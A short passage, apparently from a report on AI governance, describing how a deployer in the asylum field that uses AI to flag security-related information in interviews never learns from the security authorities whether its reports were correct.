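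Deployers may not get even basic feedback on their system's results. One deployer in the asylum field uses AI to find security-related information in interviews and sends reports to the security authorities, but is never told what happens to them. Without that feedback, it cannot learn from the authorities whether its reports were right, however carefully it assesses the system.
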